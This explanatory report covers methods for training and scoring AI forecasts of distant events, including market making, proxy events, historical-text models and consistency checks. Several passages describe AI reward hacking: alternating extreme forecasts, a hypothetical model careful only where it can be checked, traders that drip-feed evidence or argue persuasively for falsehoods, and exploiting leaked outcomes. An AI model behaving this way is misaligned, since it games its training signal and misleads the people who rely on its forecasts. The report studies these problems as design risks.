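Another option is to score each forecaster against the report k places later instead of waiting for the market to stop. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that if k is even, forecasters can earn unlimited payments by alternating between 0% and 100%. Even if the developer restricted reports to between 1% and 99%, alternating between those limits would earn 4.5 per report, and training might well produce that pattern.

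If the developer already trusts k forecasters, it can put them last, and the argument for honesty works backwards from them to the earlier ones. Models trained on resolved questions are obvious candidates for the last places. As with the hypothetical Requiem, though, accuracy on short-range questions doesn't guarantee honest effort on distant ones. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments, but nobody seems to have published a test of the full design with people or language models.

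### Markets settled at their own last price

A simpler design lets people trade contracts as usual and then pays each contract at the market's closing price. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) studies a version in which traders don't know the closing time. The design of Srinivasan and colleagues is similar, since its forecasters could also trade contracts that pay out at the last forecast. But their forecasters each act only once, on new evidence, and the last k have no stake in the final forecast. In the simpler design, traders can keep trading until the close and may profit by pushing up the price of contracts they already own.

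These contracts have no fundamental value to anchor their price. A fusion contract is worth whatever everyone expects it to close at, whether that is 0.80 or 0.10. An informed trader in an ordinary market can ignore a mistaken price and wait for the outcome, but here the mistaken price may determine the payment. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams recognise that this could become one of Keynes's beauty contests, but they suggest that traders will bet as if the real outcome mattered, because the question itself is the only thing all traders can be expected to have in mind.

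They also point out that stock markets work without a final event that reveals each share's correct value. But shares can pay dividends and these contracts can't, which weakens the comparison. Traders in a market about 2060 may also have other numbers in mind, such as the result of a well-known expert survey or the current price. Language models trained on similar text might easily settle on such a number.

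The experiments are encouraging but small or artificial. In an experiment with only six participants, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams found similar trading in self-resolving and ordinary markets. A larger experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found the two almost equally accurate. According to Lehmann, its participants used play money to bet on the share of black balls in an urn, after seeing independent draws from it. Many failed a test of whether they had understood the rules, so they may have traded as they would in an ordinary market because they didn't notice the difference. Forecasters of events in 2060 also lack evidence like these independent draws.

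*Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) compared ordinary markets with markets whose payments don't depend on an outcome. Lehmann reports that the study tested three versions, using a random closing time, a fixed one and payment at the average price, with 78 participants in total. All three were slightly less accurate than the ordinary market and did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so the participants may have had little knowledge for any market to collect.

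Forsell and colleagues ran a market in which psychologists traded on whether 24 published findings would hold up in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated earlier experiments. The repetitions took far longer than planned, so the organisers paid the traders at the final market prices instead of waiting for the results. None of the psychologists objected, and the market turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. As Lehmann points out, this is no evidence for self-resolving markets, because the psychologists traded expecting to be paid on the real results.

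### AI safety via market making

The stand-in can also be the later belief of a person who has heard more arguments. Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, a 2020 proposal for getting useful answers from AI systems that know more than their users, trains one model to predict that belief. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is as follows:

1. The first model, the market maker, predicts the probability that a human will assign to "yes" at the end.
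2. A second model, the trader, sees the prediction and writes an argument meant to move the human as far from it as possible.
3. The market maker sees the argument and makes a new prediction.
4. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing.

Training penalises each of the market maker's predictions for its distance from the human's final belief, and rewards the trader for how far its arguments move the prediction. The developer then discards the trader and uses the market maker to answer questions. If training works, the market maker's first answer already accounts for the arguments a trader could have made.

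For the fusion question, the market maker might first predict 0.30. If the trader can show that the expected cost reductions have no precedent, the human might move to 0.10, which would make 0.30 a poor prediction. A prediction of 0.10 is stable only if no further argument would move the human away from it.

The trader must care only about its reward for the current step, because a trader that planned ahead could release its evidence in small pieces to collect more reward. A more basic difference from the market of Srinivasan and colleagues is that their later forecasters have independent evidence, whereas the trader chooses arguments for their effect on the human. If the human doesn't allow for that selection, the procedure can end in a firmly held false belief.

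Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments might convince the human more than true ones. He suggests letting the trader question earlier copies of itself and inspect their internal workings, so that it can earn a reward by exposing an earlier lie. This could catch claims that a model knew to be false, but it would be less useful against an honest argument about 2060 that convinces everyone involved and turns out to be wrong.

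An early commenter also argued that market making requires the human to follow the whole argument, whereas the judge of a debate between two AI systems only has to decide which side is better. The commenter estimated that adding up N numbers, when each argument can cover only two of them, would take about log N steps in a debate and about N in market making. Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the market maker's answers to smaller problems, such as the sum of half the list. The commenter objected that this could become circular outside arithmetic, where it is often unclear which problem is smaller. This objection seems especially strong for a forecast about 2060, because it is unclear how to break such a forecast down into claims that a human can check.

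The published tests cover only parts of the proposal. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) showed that open-weight language models could play the roles, but did not implement the training. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. In each run, copies of the same model played both roles, and the market maker gave its own judgment instead of predicting a human's. The process ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another.

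Gho and colleagues compared the final judgments with each model's first answers. Average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen models, depending on the test. For the GPT and Llama models, the average change ranged from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 1. The open model gpt-oss-120b became less accurate on four of the five tests.

Gho and colleagues didn't train the models either, so their results show how models respond to arguments against their answers but don't test the proposed rewards. Some of the gains may also have come from having the models reconsider the question. All the questions had reference answers, so the researchers could tell that the arguments sometimes moved a model away from the right one.

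## Early events as stand-ins for distant outcomes

A developer who doesn't want to score forecasts against opinions can instead score forecasts of an event that resolves soon and bears on the distant outcome. For fusion in 2060, that event might be a fusion plant selling electricity to a grid by 2032. Whether that happens will be a matter of fact, so a proper scoring rule rewards the model for reporting its honest estimate. But the link between the early event and the distant one is still a matter of judgment, and nobody can check that judgment until 2061.

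### What the early outcome tests

Call the early event S and the distant one L. The forecast of L then follows from three probabilities:

P(L) = P(L|S) × P(S) + P(L|not S) × P(not S),

where P(L|S) is the probability of L if S happens. The table shows one possible set of answers from a model.

| Probability | Model's answer | When an outcome can test it |
|---|---|---|
| P(S) | 0.25 | 2032 |
| P(L given S) | 0.60 | 2061, if S happened |
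| P(L given not S) | 0.20 | 2061, if S did not happen |

The model's forecast for fusion in 2060 is 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.30. In 2032 the developer can score only the 0.25, the model's probability for the early event.

A second model might also give S a probability of 0.25 but forecast that the first plants will be too expensive to spread. If its conditional probabilities are 0.11 with S and 0.03 without S, its forecast for 2060 is 0.05. The two models get identical scores in 2032 whatever happens, although the first model's forecast for 2060 is six times as high.

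As long as the conditional probabilities stay the same, better forecasts of S have a limited effect on the forecast of L. Raising P(S) by 0.10 raises the first model's P(L) by 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.04, and P(L) stays between 0.20 and 0.60 whatever the value of P(S).

The developer could also score the forecast of L itself in 2032, against a stand-in of 0.60 if S happened and 0.20 if it didn't. This stand-in averages 0.30, so it is unbiased in the sense of Witkowski and colleagues, provided all three probabilities are right. But a model that supplies its own conditional probabilities can guarantee a perfect score by setting both to 0.50 and reporting 0.50 for L. The conditional probabilities therefore have to come from another source, such as other forecasters or past data.

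### Choosing the early event

In *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, Tereick judges an early event by two measures from medical testing. Sensitivity is P(S|L), the chance that the early event happens if the distant one will happen. Specificity is P(not S|not L), the chance that the early event doesn't happen if the distant one won't. A perfect stand-in would score 1 on both. In the first model, the fusion plant has a sensitivity of 0.15/0.30 = 0.50 and a specificity of 0.60/0.70 = 0.86.

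It is easy to make one measure perfect if the other can be poor. Tereick's distant question is whether AI will have superhuman abilities on a broad range of cognitive tasks in 50 years. Asking the same question about five years from now gives perfect specificity, but a "no" would be very weak evidence about the distant outcome. His more useful early event was an AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. That has since happened, but people can still disagree about what it implies for the distant question.

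Tereick proposes that experts write the early questions and forecasters answer them. An expert can distinguish possible futures that others would never think of, such as one in which researchers reach a technical milestone known only to specialists. A good forecaster can assign that milestone a sensible probability once an expert has described it.

The forecasters' answers can also be used to estimate how useful the question is. With the first model's numbers, the expected log penalty for forecasting L is 0.611 today and 0.544 after S resolves, so the early event is expected to remove 11% of the uncertainty. A developer can reward question writers for this reduction immediately, but the reward then depends on the forecasters' opinion of how informative the event is.

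Tereick suggests adapting a version of the Bayesian truth serum to score the conditional probabilities. Each forecaster reports P(S) and P(L|S), and the outcome of S determines the score for P(S). The scheme picks two other forecasters at random and compares their reports with the original forecaster's. If the peer who is closer on P(S) is further away on P(L|S), the original forecaster gets a penalty. For example, a forecaster might report 0.25 for P(S) and 0.11 for P(L|S), while one peer reports 0.30 and 0.60 and the other reports 0.70 and 0.15. The first peer is closer on P(S) but further away on P(L|S), so the forecaster loses points.

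The scheme assumes that the same deep facts influence S, L and the forecasters' evidence. For AI, these might include physical limits on computing. It also requires forecasters to know more about the deep facts than about contingent matters such as office politics at a leading company. Forecasters who agree about S have then probably seen similar evidence, and should also agree about L given S. But the scheme penalizes a forecaster who has a sound but unusual reason to expect S without L. Forecasters therefore again have an incentive to match the consensus on the probabilities that the early outcome doesn't test.

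Using several early events can help. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend clusters of warning signs that each correlate strongly with the distant outcome but weakly with one another. They also recommend pairing every question that takes years to resolve with a reciprocal scoring question, which scores forecasters against other forecasters' answers and so gives them feedback within days. They call the outcome a gold standard and the other forecasters' answers a silver standard.

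### The surrogate index

With enough similar past cases, a developer can estimate how early events relate to distant outcomes. Economists do this with a surrogate index, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines as a prediction of a long-run outcome from short-term measures and background information. Companies use it to judge randomised experiments before the long-run results arrive.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) reviews the method, which Athey and colleagues proposed. Researchers first use older data to estimate

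μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average long-run outcome Y for people with early results s and background x. They then compare the average of μ in the treated group with its average in the control group.

Suppose a subscription service knows that past customers who stayed for three months brought in $100 over 18 months, and those who left sooner brought in $20. In an experiment, a discount raises the share who stay from 50% to 60%. The index predicts a gain of 0.10 × ($100 − $20) = $8 per customer.

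This prediction depends on three assumptions. The experiment must assign the discount independently of other influences on the results, as randomisation does. The old relationship between staying and later revenue must still hold. Most importantly, the discount must affect later revenue only through whether the customer stays, an assumption called surrogacy. This means that once the company knows whether a customer stayed, also knowing whether that customer got the discount would not improve its prediction.

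In the example, surrogacy fails if the extra customers stayed only for the low price and bring in $30 each instead of $100. The true gain is then $1 per customer, not $8. If the discount also costs the company $5 for each customer who would have stayed anyway, the gain becomes a loss of $1.50, even though more customers stayed. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy can also fail when an unmeasured factor influences both the early and the late outcomes, which can make the estimated effect too large. Adding more early measures helps capture effects that a single measure would miss, but hidden factors can still distort the estimate.

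The method can work well over moderate periods. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a treatment's true effect on revenue over 18 months with the effect the index had predicted. After the first month, the two estimates were indistinguishable. Choosing whom to treat based on revenue in the first one to six months, without converting it into a long-run prediction, did not detectably improve on the existing policy. The early measures were useful only because the researchers had data on how they related to later revenue.

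For fusion, a developer could look at how often other energy technologies reached a 1% share after their first commercial plant. There are few such cases, and fusion may differ from all of them. A government subsidy could also help a plant open by 2032 without making fusion any cheaper, much as the discount briefly kept customers who then left.

Surrogacy also matters for the forecaster's evidence. The second model expects fusion to stay expensive even if the first plant succeeds, so its evidence is relevant to L even once S is known. If the developer scores it against an index of 0.60 or 0.20, its best report is 0.30, although it believes the probability of L is 0.05. The same problem arises when a model is scored against a market price that doesn't reflect what the model knows.

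### Which events by 2030 would change minds about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it, to look for early events that would settle their disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project and defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover.

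Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's moved from 25% to 20%. Several participants attributed their changes to outside events, such as the political response to GPT-4, rather than the debate.

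Participants and organisers proposed about 250 early questions and selected the most promising for forecasting. The table shows some results. "Information" is the expected reduction in uncertainty about a catastrophe from learning the answer to the early question, as a percentage of the reduction from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. On this scale, the fusion plant in the earlier example would get 11%.

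| Event by 2030 | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Information | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% / 32.4% | 2.43% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Major powers at war for at least a year | 40% / 18.9% | 2.04% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 0.00% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, get resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 22.8% | 1.35% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 0.90% |
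| Superforecasters' median extinction risk from AI reaches 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 0.43% | 1.00% / 0.02% | 1.15% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 25% | 0.00% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.00% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person's beliefs.

Each group's most informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would suggest new evidence. But these questions would resolve on an opinion about the distant outcome, so a model trained on them would again learn to predict what others will believe.

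The question about AI evaluators, such as METR, reduced the disagreement between the two sides the most. In a typical pair, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the gap widens to about 30.3 points because the concerned participant becomes much more worried. If they don't, it narrows to 19.2 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, expect the gap to narrow by about 5%, to 21.48 points. A simple weighted average of the two gaps gives about 21.7 points.

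The concerned participant in this pair has no reason to expect the gap to narrow. That person gives the evaluators a 31.5% chance of finding the abilities, and at that probability the average gap stays at 22.7 points, as the martingale property requires. The expected narrowing comes from giving weight to the sceptic's lower forecast of 15%.

Two AI models that disagreed like this pair could both learn the correct probability for the evaluators' findings and still be at least 19 points apart on the risk of catastrophe. Nearly all their disagreement is about the conditional probabilities, which the early outcome doesn't test.

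Better questions may exist, and several events together might be more informative than any one of them, but the project didn't measure combinations. For at least half of the participants in each group, their own best question was worth at least 5% (concerned) or 9% (sceptics) of the maximum. But a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect that forecast to move much. The chance that they will later put the risk above 1% can be at most 10%, since otherwise today's forecast would have to be higher.

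Waiting longer would help only the concerned participants. The question of whether the economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was worth 8.93% of the maximum to the median concerned participant, more than any question about 2030, but only 0.02% to the median sceptic.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The sceptics came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, first alone and then in teams, and wrote explanations meant to persuade one another. The superforecasters' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%.

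*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, says participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and superforecasters. Their score depended on their predictions of others' forecasts, so it didn't directly reward them for forecasting extinction accurately. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says most of the prize money rewarded persuasion, predicting others' forecasts and forecasting intermediate events such as a small pandemic.

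Participants with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risks. Among the AI experts, the median estimate for AI-caused extinction was 3%, but among the five in the top fifth by reciprocal score it was 0.24%. If reciprocal scores track long-range accuracy, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. Rewarding a model for these predictions might therefore teach it about superforecasters rather than about extinction.

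*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when an outcome was less likely to embarrass them. This resembles the worry about Requiem, the hypothetical model that is careful only on questions its developer can check. But people who expect AI to become dangerous only in the distant future would also make extreme forecasts only at long range.

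By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a statistically insignificant difference.

Individual participants did not beat the simple methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but not that it beat trend extrapolation. The simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A model rewarded on similar questions could score well by extending trends, without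 learning to recognise when a trend is about to break.

### What the missing correlation means for training

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about the risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on the 38 questions therefore gave no reason to favour the people who expected catastrophe or the people who didn't. If two AI models disagreed in the same way and had equally good short-range scores, a developer could not use those scores to decide which model to trust about 2100.

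But the study could have missed a real relationship. With 38 questions, some of them affected by the same surprise about AI progress, luck accounts for part of the differences in accuracy. If skill explained only a tenth of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.09. With 169 people, the standard error is about 0.08, so the study would probably not have distinguished a correlation that small from zero.

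More fundamentally, the institute compared accuracy on short-range questions with beliefs about 2100, because nobody can yet measure accuracy about 2100. If the correct forecast is 1%, all the accurate participants might say 1%, while half of the others say 0.1% and half say 10%. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between short-range accuracy and the size of the forecast would be zero, even though only the accurate participants were right about the distant risk.

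The result is also of little use for predicting the effect of training. The tournament compared people who already held their views, whereas training on thousands of short-range outcomes changes the model. The model might learn how quickly new technologies spread, which would also improve its conditional probabilities for distant events, or it might equally learn to extend trends. The tournament provides no evidence either way, because nobody trained the participants on the outcomes and then asked them about 2100 again.

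More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Their Brier scores on this question will differ by only 0.008 if he hasn't, but by 0.15 in the experts' favour if he has. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much such results should affect trust in forecasts about 2100. The 2030 questions will test forecasts made eight years ahead, while the forecasts about 2100 look 78 years ahead.

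## Tests on past decades and checks of logical consistency

A developer can test long-range forecasting now, without relying on anyone's opinion of the future, in two ways. The first is to ask about decades that are already over. Current models have read about those decades, so the forecaster has to be a model trained only on text from before a chosen date. If that text ends in 1930, the developer can ask the model about 1965 and score the answer immediately. The second is to check whether a model's forecasts contradict one another, which is even faster because it requires no outcomes.

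### Models trained only on old text

The largest published model of this kind is probably talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present their model TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. A group of economic historians made Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters and cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946.

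Other projects use more recent cutoff dates for training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a 3.1-billion-word collection of Polish text from before 1918, lists several. For example, ChronoGPT has one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Its developers wanted to test financial forecasts without the model using later knowledge, but the oldest versions could also answer 25-year questions that have now resolved.

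Tests on past years can greatly overstate a model's skill if the model has already read about those years. In *NoLBERT Calls It*, Vatsal (2026) forecast whether executives would say particular words on their companies' earnings calls. One model was trained on general English text from 1976 to 1995, and another on modern financial text. They were about equally accurate on calls from 2025 and 2026. But tests on years the models had already read about inflated the modern model's performance 5.5 times as much as the older model's.

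### Surprise at later events

The nearest thing to a long-range forecasting result comes from talkie. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable the model found each text. The measure is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) / length in bytes.

The model's surprise at events rose after 1930, especially for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This might mean that its ability to predict events declines over a few decades and then stays about the same.

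But the measure depends on vocabulary as well as foresight. A model trained on text up to 1930 would assign a low probability to a sentence about transistors even if it forecast great advances in electronics. A developer could reduce this problem by comparing two sentences that differ only in the outcome. If "yes" takes 3 fewer bits than "no", the model gives it 2³ = 8 times the probability, which implies a probability of 8/9, or 0.89. Wording can still distort the result. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that modern models sometimes did worse than chance at picking authentic period answers because they assigned higher probabilities to answers in modern language.

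Nobody seems to have published Brier scores for a historical model on dated questions decades ahead. *FOReCAst* (2025) tested shorter distances and found no systematic decline in accuracy as questions moved further from a model's cut-off. GPT-2, for instance, whose training text ended in December 2017, was not clearly more accurate on events of 2018 than on those of 2020. The lack of decline may only mean that these models forecast poorly at every distance.

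### Scarce text and weak models

Historical models are weak even on the periods their training text covers. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025 that a modern model could identify. The table shows how often each model's answer showed knowledge of the event, even if it gave the wrong year.

| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Events before cut-off | Events after cut-off |
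|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

When the answer also had to give the right year, talkie's score on earlier events fell to 34.5% and TypewriterLM's to 6.2%. On the questions in *Chronologic* that test knowledge of the past, talkie, which was trained only on old text, scored 22.6, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, a current model, scored 98.2.

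One reason is that nobody can produce more text from 1913. Luo and colleagues went through their collection more than two and a half times during training, and nearly 98% of it came from books in Harvard's libraries. Scanning errors make the shortage worse. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts that the model isn't supposed to know.

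In April, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would be a big improvement, but the model would still be far less capable than those anyone would want to use for forecasts about 2060. If it made bad forecasts about 1965, it would be hard to tell whether the problem was the question or the model.

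### Leaks and hindsight

The last column of the table probably understates how much information about later events got into the training text, because these models can't recall much of what they were trained on. Talkie recalls only 53.3% of earlier events, so its 0.9% recall of later ones suggests that its training text covered at least 1.7% of them. Levine and colleagues report that it can recall some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, including one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals whose later issues the library had catalogued under the year the series began.

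A leak of 1% or 2% may be tolerable in a test that averages over many questions. It is more dangerous in training, because the algorithm would reward the model for exactly those answers that relied on leaked information about the outcome.

Hindsight can also enter through the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model that knows the question is being scored in 2025 can work out that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not be known until 2026, when she would have turned 100. In one published set of test questions, at least 3.8% had resolved only because the event happened early. In another set, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

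Questions written from news reports have a related weakness. The news mostly covers things that happened, so a model can guess the answer from the question alone. Paleka and colleagues found a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. Even weak classifiers were right on more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set. Similarly, only someone who knows about the Berlin Wall would think of asking a model whose training data ends in 1930 whether a wall will divide Berlin in 1965. A safer method is to ask the same question about every country on a fixed list, or about every series in a statistical yearbook.

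Search engines also leak information about later events, even when the user restricts the dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" on pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if the pages were old, their ranking probably reflected what happened later.

### The record of human forecasters

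People made long-range forecasts long before language models did, but few of those forecasts can be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether they were right depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or millions.

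Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the US population aged 14 and over in 2000, the reviewers' two sources disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline for judging how hard the questions had been. Apparently, nobody connected with the best-known studies ever checked the results, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. A developer could avoid some of these problems with a historical model by making it give probabilities for precise questions and scoring its forecasts immediately.

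The best exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, in which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. The forecasters estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes. The table shows average Brier scores.

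| Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Accuracy declined as the forecasts extended further into the future, but even at 25 years the forecasters beat the assumption that nothing would change. They also beat a rule that assigned every country the same probability, equal to the rate at which such changes later occurred, though nobody could have known that rate in advance. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists assigned an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists on borders were no more accurate than the other forecasters.

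The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. All the nuclear successes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could choose only multiples of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero.

Still, the study is strong evidence that forecasting 25 years ahead is possible. It also shows that the skill can depend on the subject. Knowing about nuclear programmes helped people forecast nuclear weapons, but knowing about secession and border disputes didn't help them forecast borders. If language models are similar, a good record on slow-moving political questions would be weak evidence that they can forecast energy technology.

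### From 1950–1980 to 2030–2060

Suppose a developer trained a model to forecast from 1950, using the outcomes of the next 30 years, and it became good at forecasting 1980. Some of what it learned should be useful for forecasting 2060, such as how long large construction programmes take, how rarely borders move and how often official targets slip. Other lessons would apply only to that period. There were no nuclear power stations in 1950, but by 1980 several countries relied on them for much of their electricity. A model trained on those decades might learn that a new source of energy spreads quickly once it works, while one trained on 1980 to 2010, when nuclear construction slowed in many countries, might learn the opposite. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns that, over shorter periods too, a model may learn patterns that fail in an economic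 downturn.

A developer could measure the carry-over by training on one period and testing on the next, but the past century contains only three separate 30-year periods. Outcomes within each period are also correlated, as they are for questions about 2060. Paleka and colleagues point out that this correlation rewards gambling. If a model assumes one outcome of a 50/50 election and bases all its other forecasts on it, the model has an even chance of an excellent score.

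Training on questions from a period also makes that period's remaining questions less useful, because learning the outcome of a question about 1945 reveals many answers about 1950. Paleka and colleagues note that sorting the training questions by date doesn't fully solve this, because the model then practises forecasting only a short time beyond what it has just learned. A developer who wants 30-year forecasts would have to withhold every outcome from those 30 years until the model had answered.

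Another obstacle is that this training improves a model whose data ends in 1950, while the developer wants forecasts from a current model. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* suggests training current models on past events they recall poorly, or on invented alternative outcomes. Both might work for obscure events, but a current model will almost certainly recall who won the Cold War. Historical models are therefore more useful for comparing training methods than for producing the final forecaster.

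### Contradictory forecasts

Anyone can already detect some errors in forecasts about 2060, because probabilities have to obey certain rules. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces an automatic test based on these rules, which generates sets of related questions and compares a model's answers. The table applies four such rules to fusion. A is the event that fusion supplies at least 1% of electricity in 2060, and B is the event that a fusion plant sells electricity by 2032.

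| Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.30 and 0.80 |
| If A implies C, P(A) ≤ P(C) | 0.30 for at least 1%, but 0.25 for at least 0.5% |
| P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B) | 0.10 for both, but 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, but 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.65 |

The paper compares violations of different rules by how much a trader could earn from them without risk. Suppose a model's fair prices are $0.30 for a contract on A and $0.80 for a contract on "not A". A trader can sell the model both contracts for $1.10 and will later pay out $1 whichever event happens, so the model is certain to lose $0.10.

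The actual measure pays the trader by the log score instead of by contracts. The trader replaces the model's two answers, a for A and b for "not A", with a consistent pair, p and 1 − p, and earns the improvement in log score. The largest profit the trader can guarantee is

−2 log[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

For answers of 0.30 and 0.80, the trader secures a profit of 0.013 by choosing p = 0.247. If the two answers add up to 1, the profit is zero. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where small differences matter more. Answers of 0.55 and 0.55 allow a profit of 0.010, while 0.11 and 0.99, which also add up to 1.10, allow 0.057.

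The paper found that models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores on resolved questions. This makes consistency a useful early indication of which model to trust, but it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate, since more capable models may simply be better at both. The paper also provides questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers can measure consistency now and compare it with accuracy later.

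Training on outcomes seems to improve consistency as a side effect. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 52,000 questions drawn from the news. The reward combined correct answers with a version of the Brier score and didn't include consistency, but they report large improvements on consistency tests of long-term forecasts. This is some evidence that short-range training affects distant forecasts too, although the tests don't measure whether those forecasts are right.

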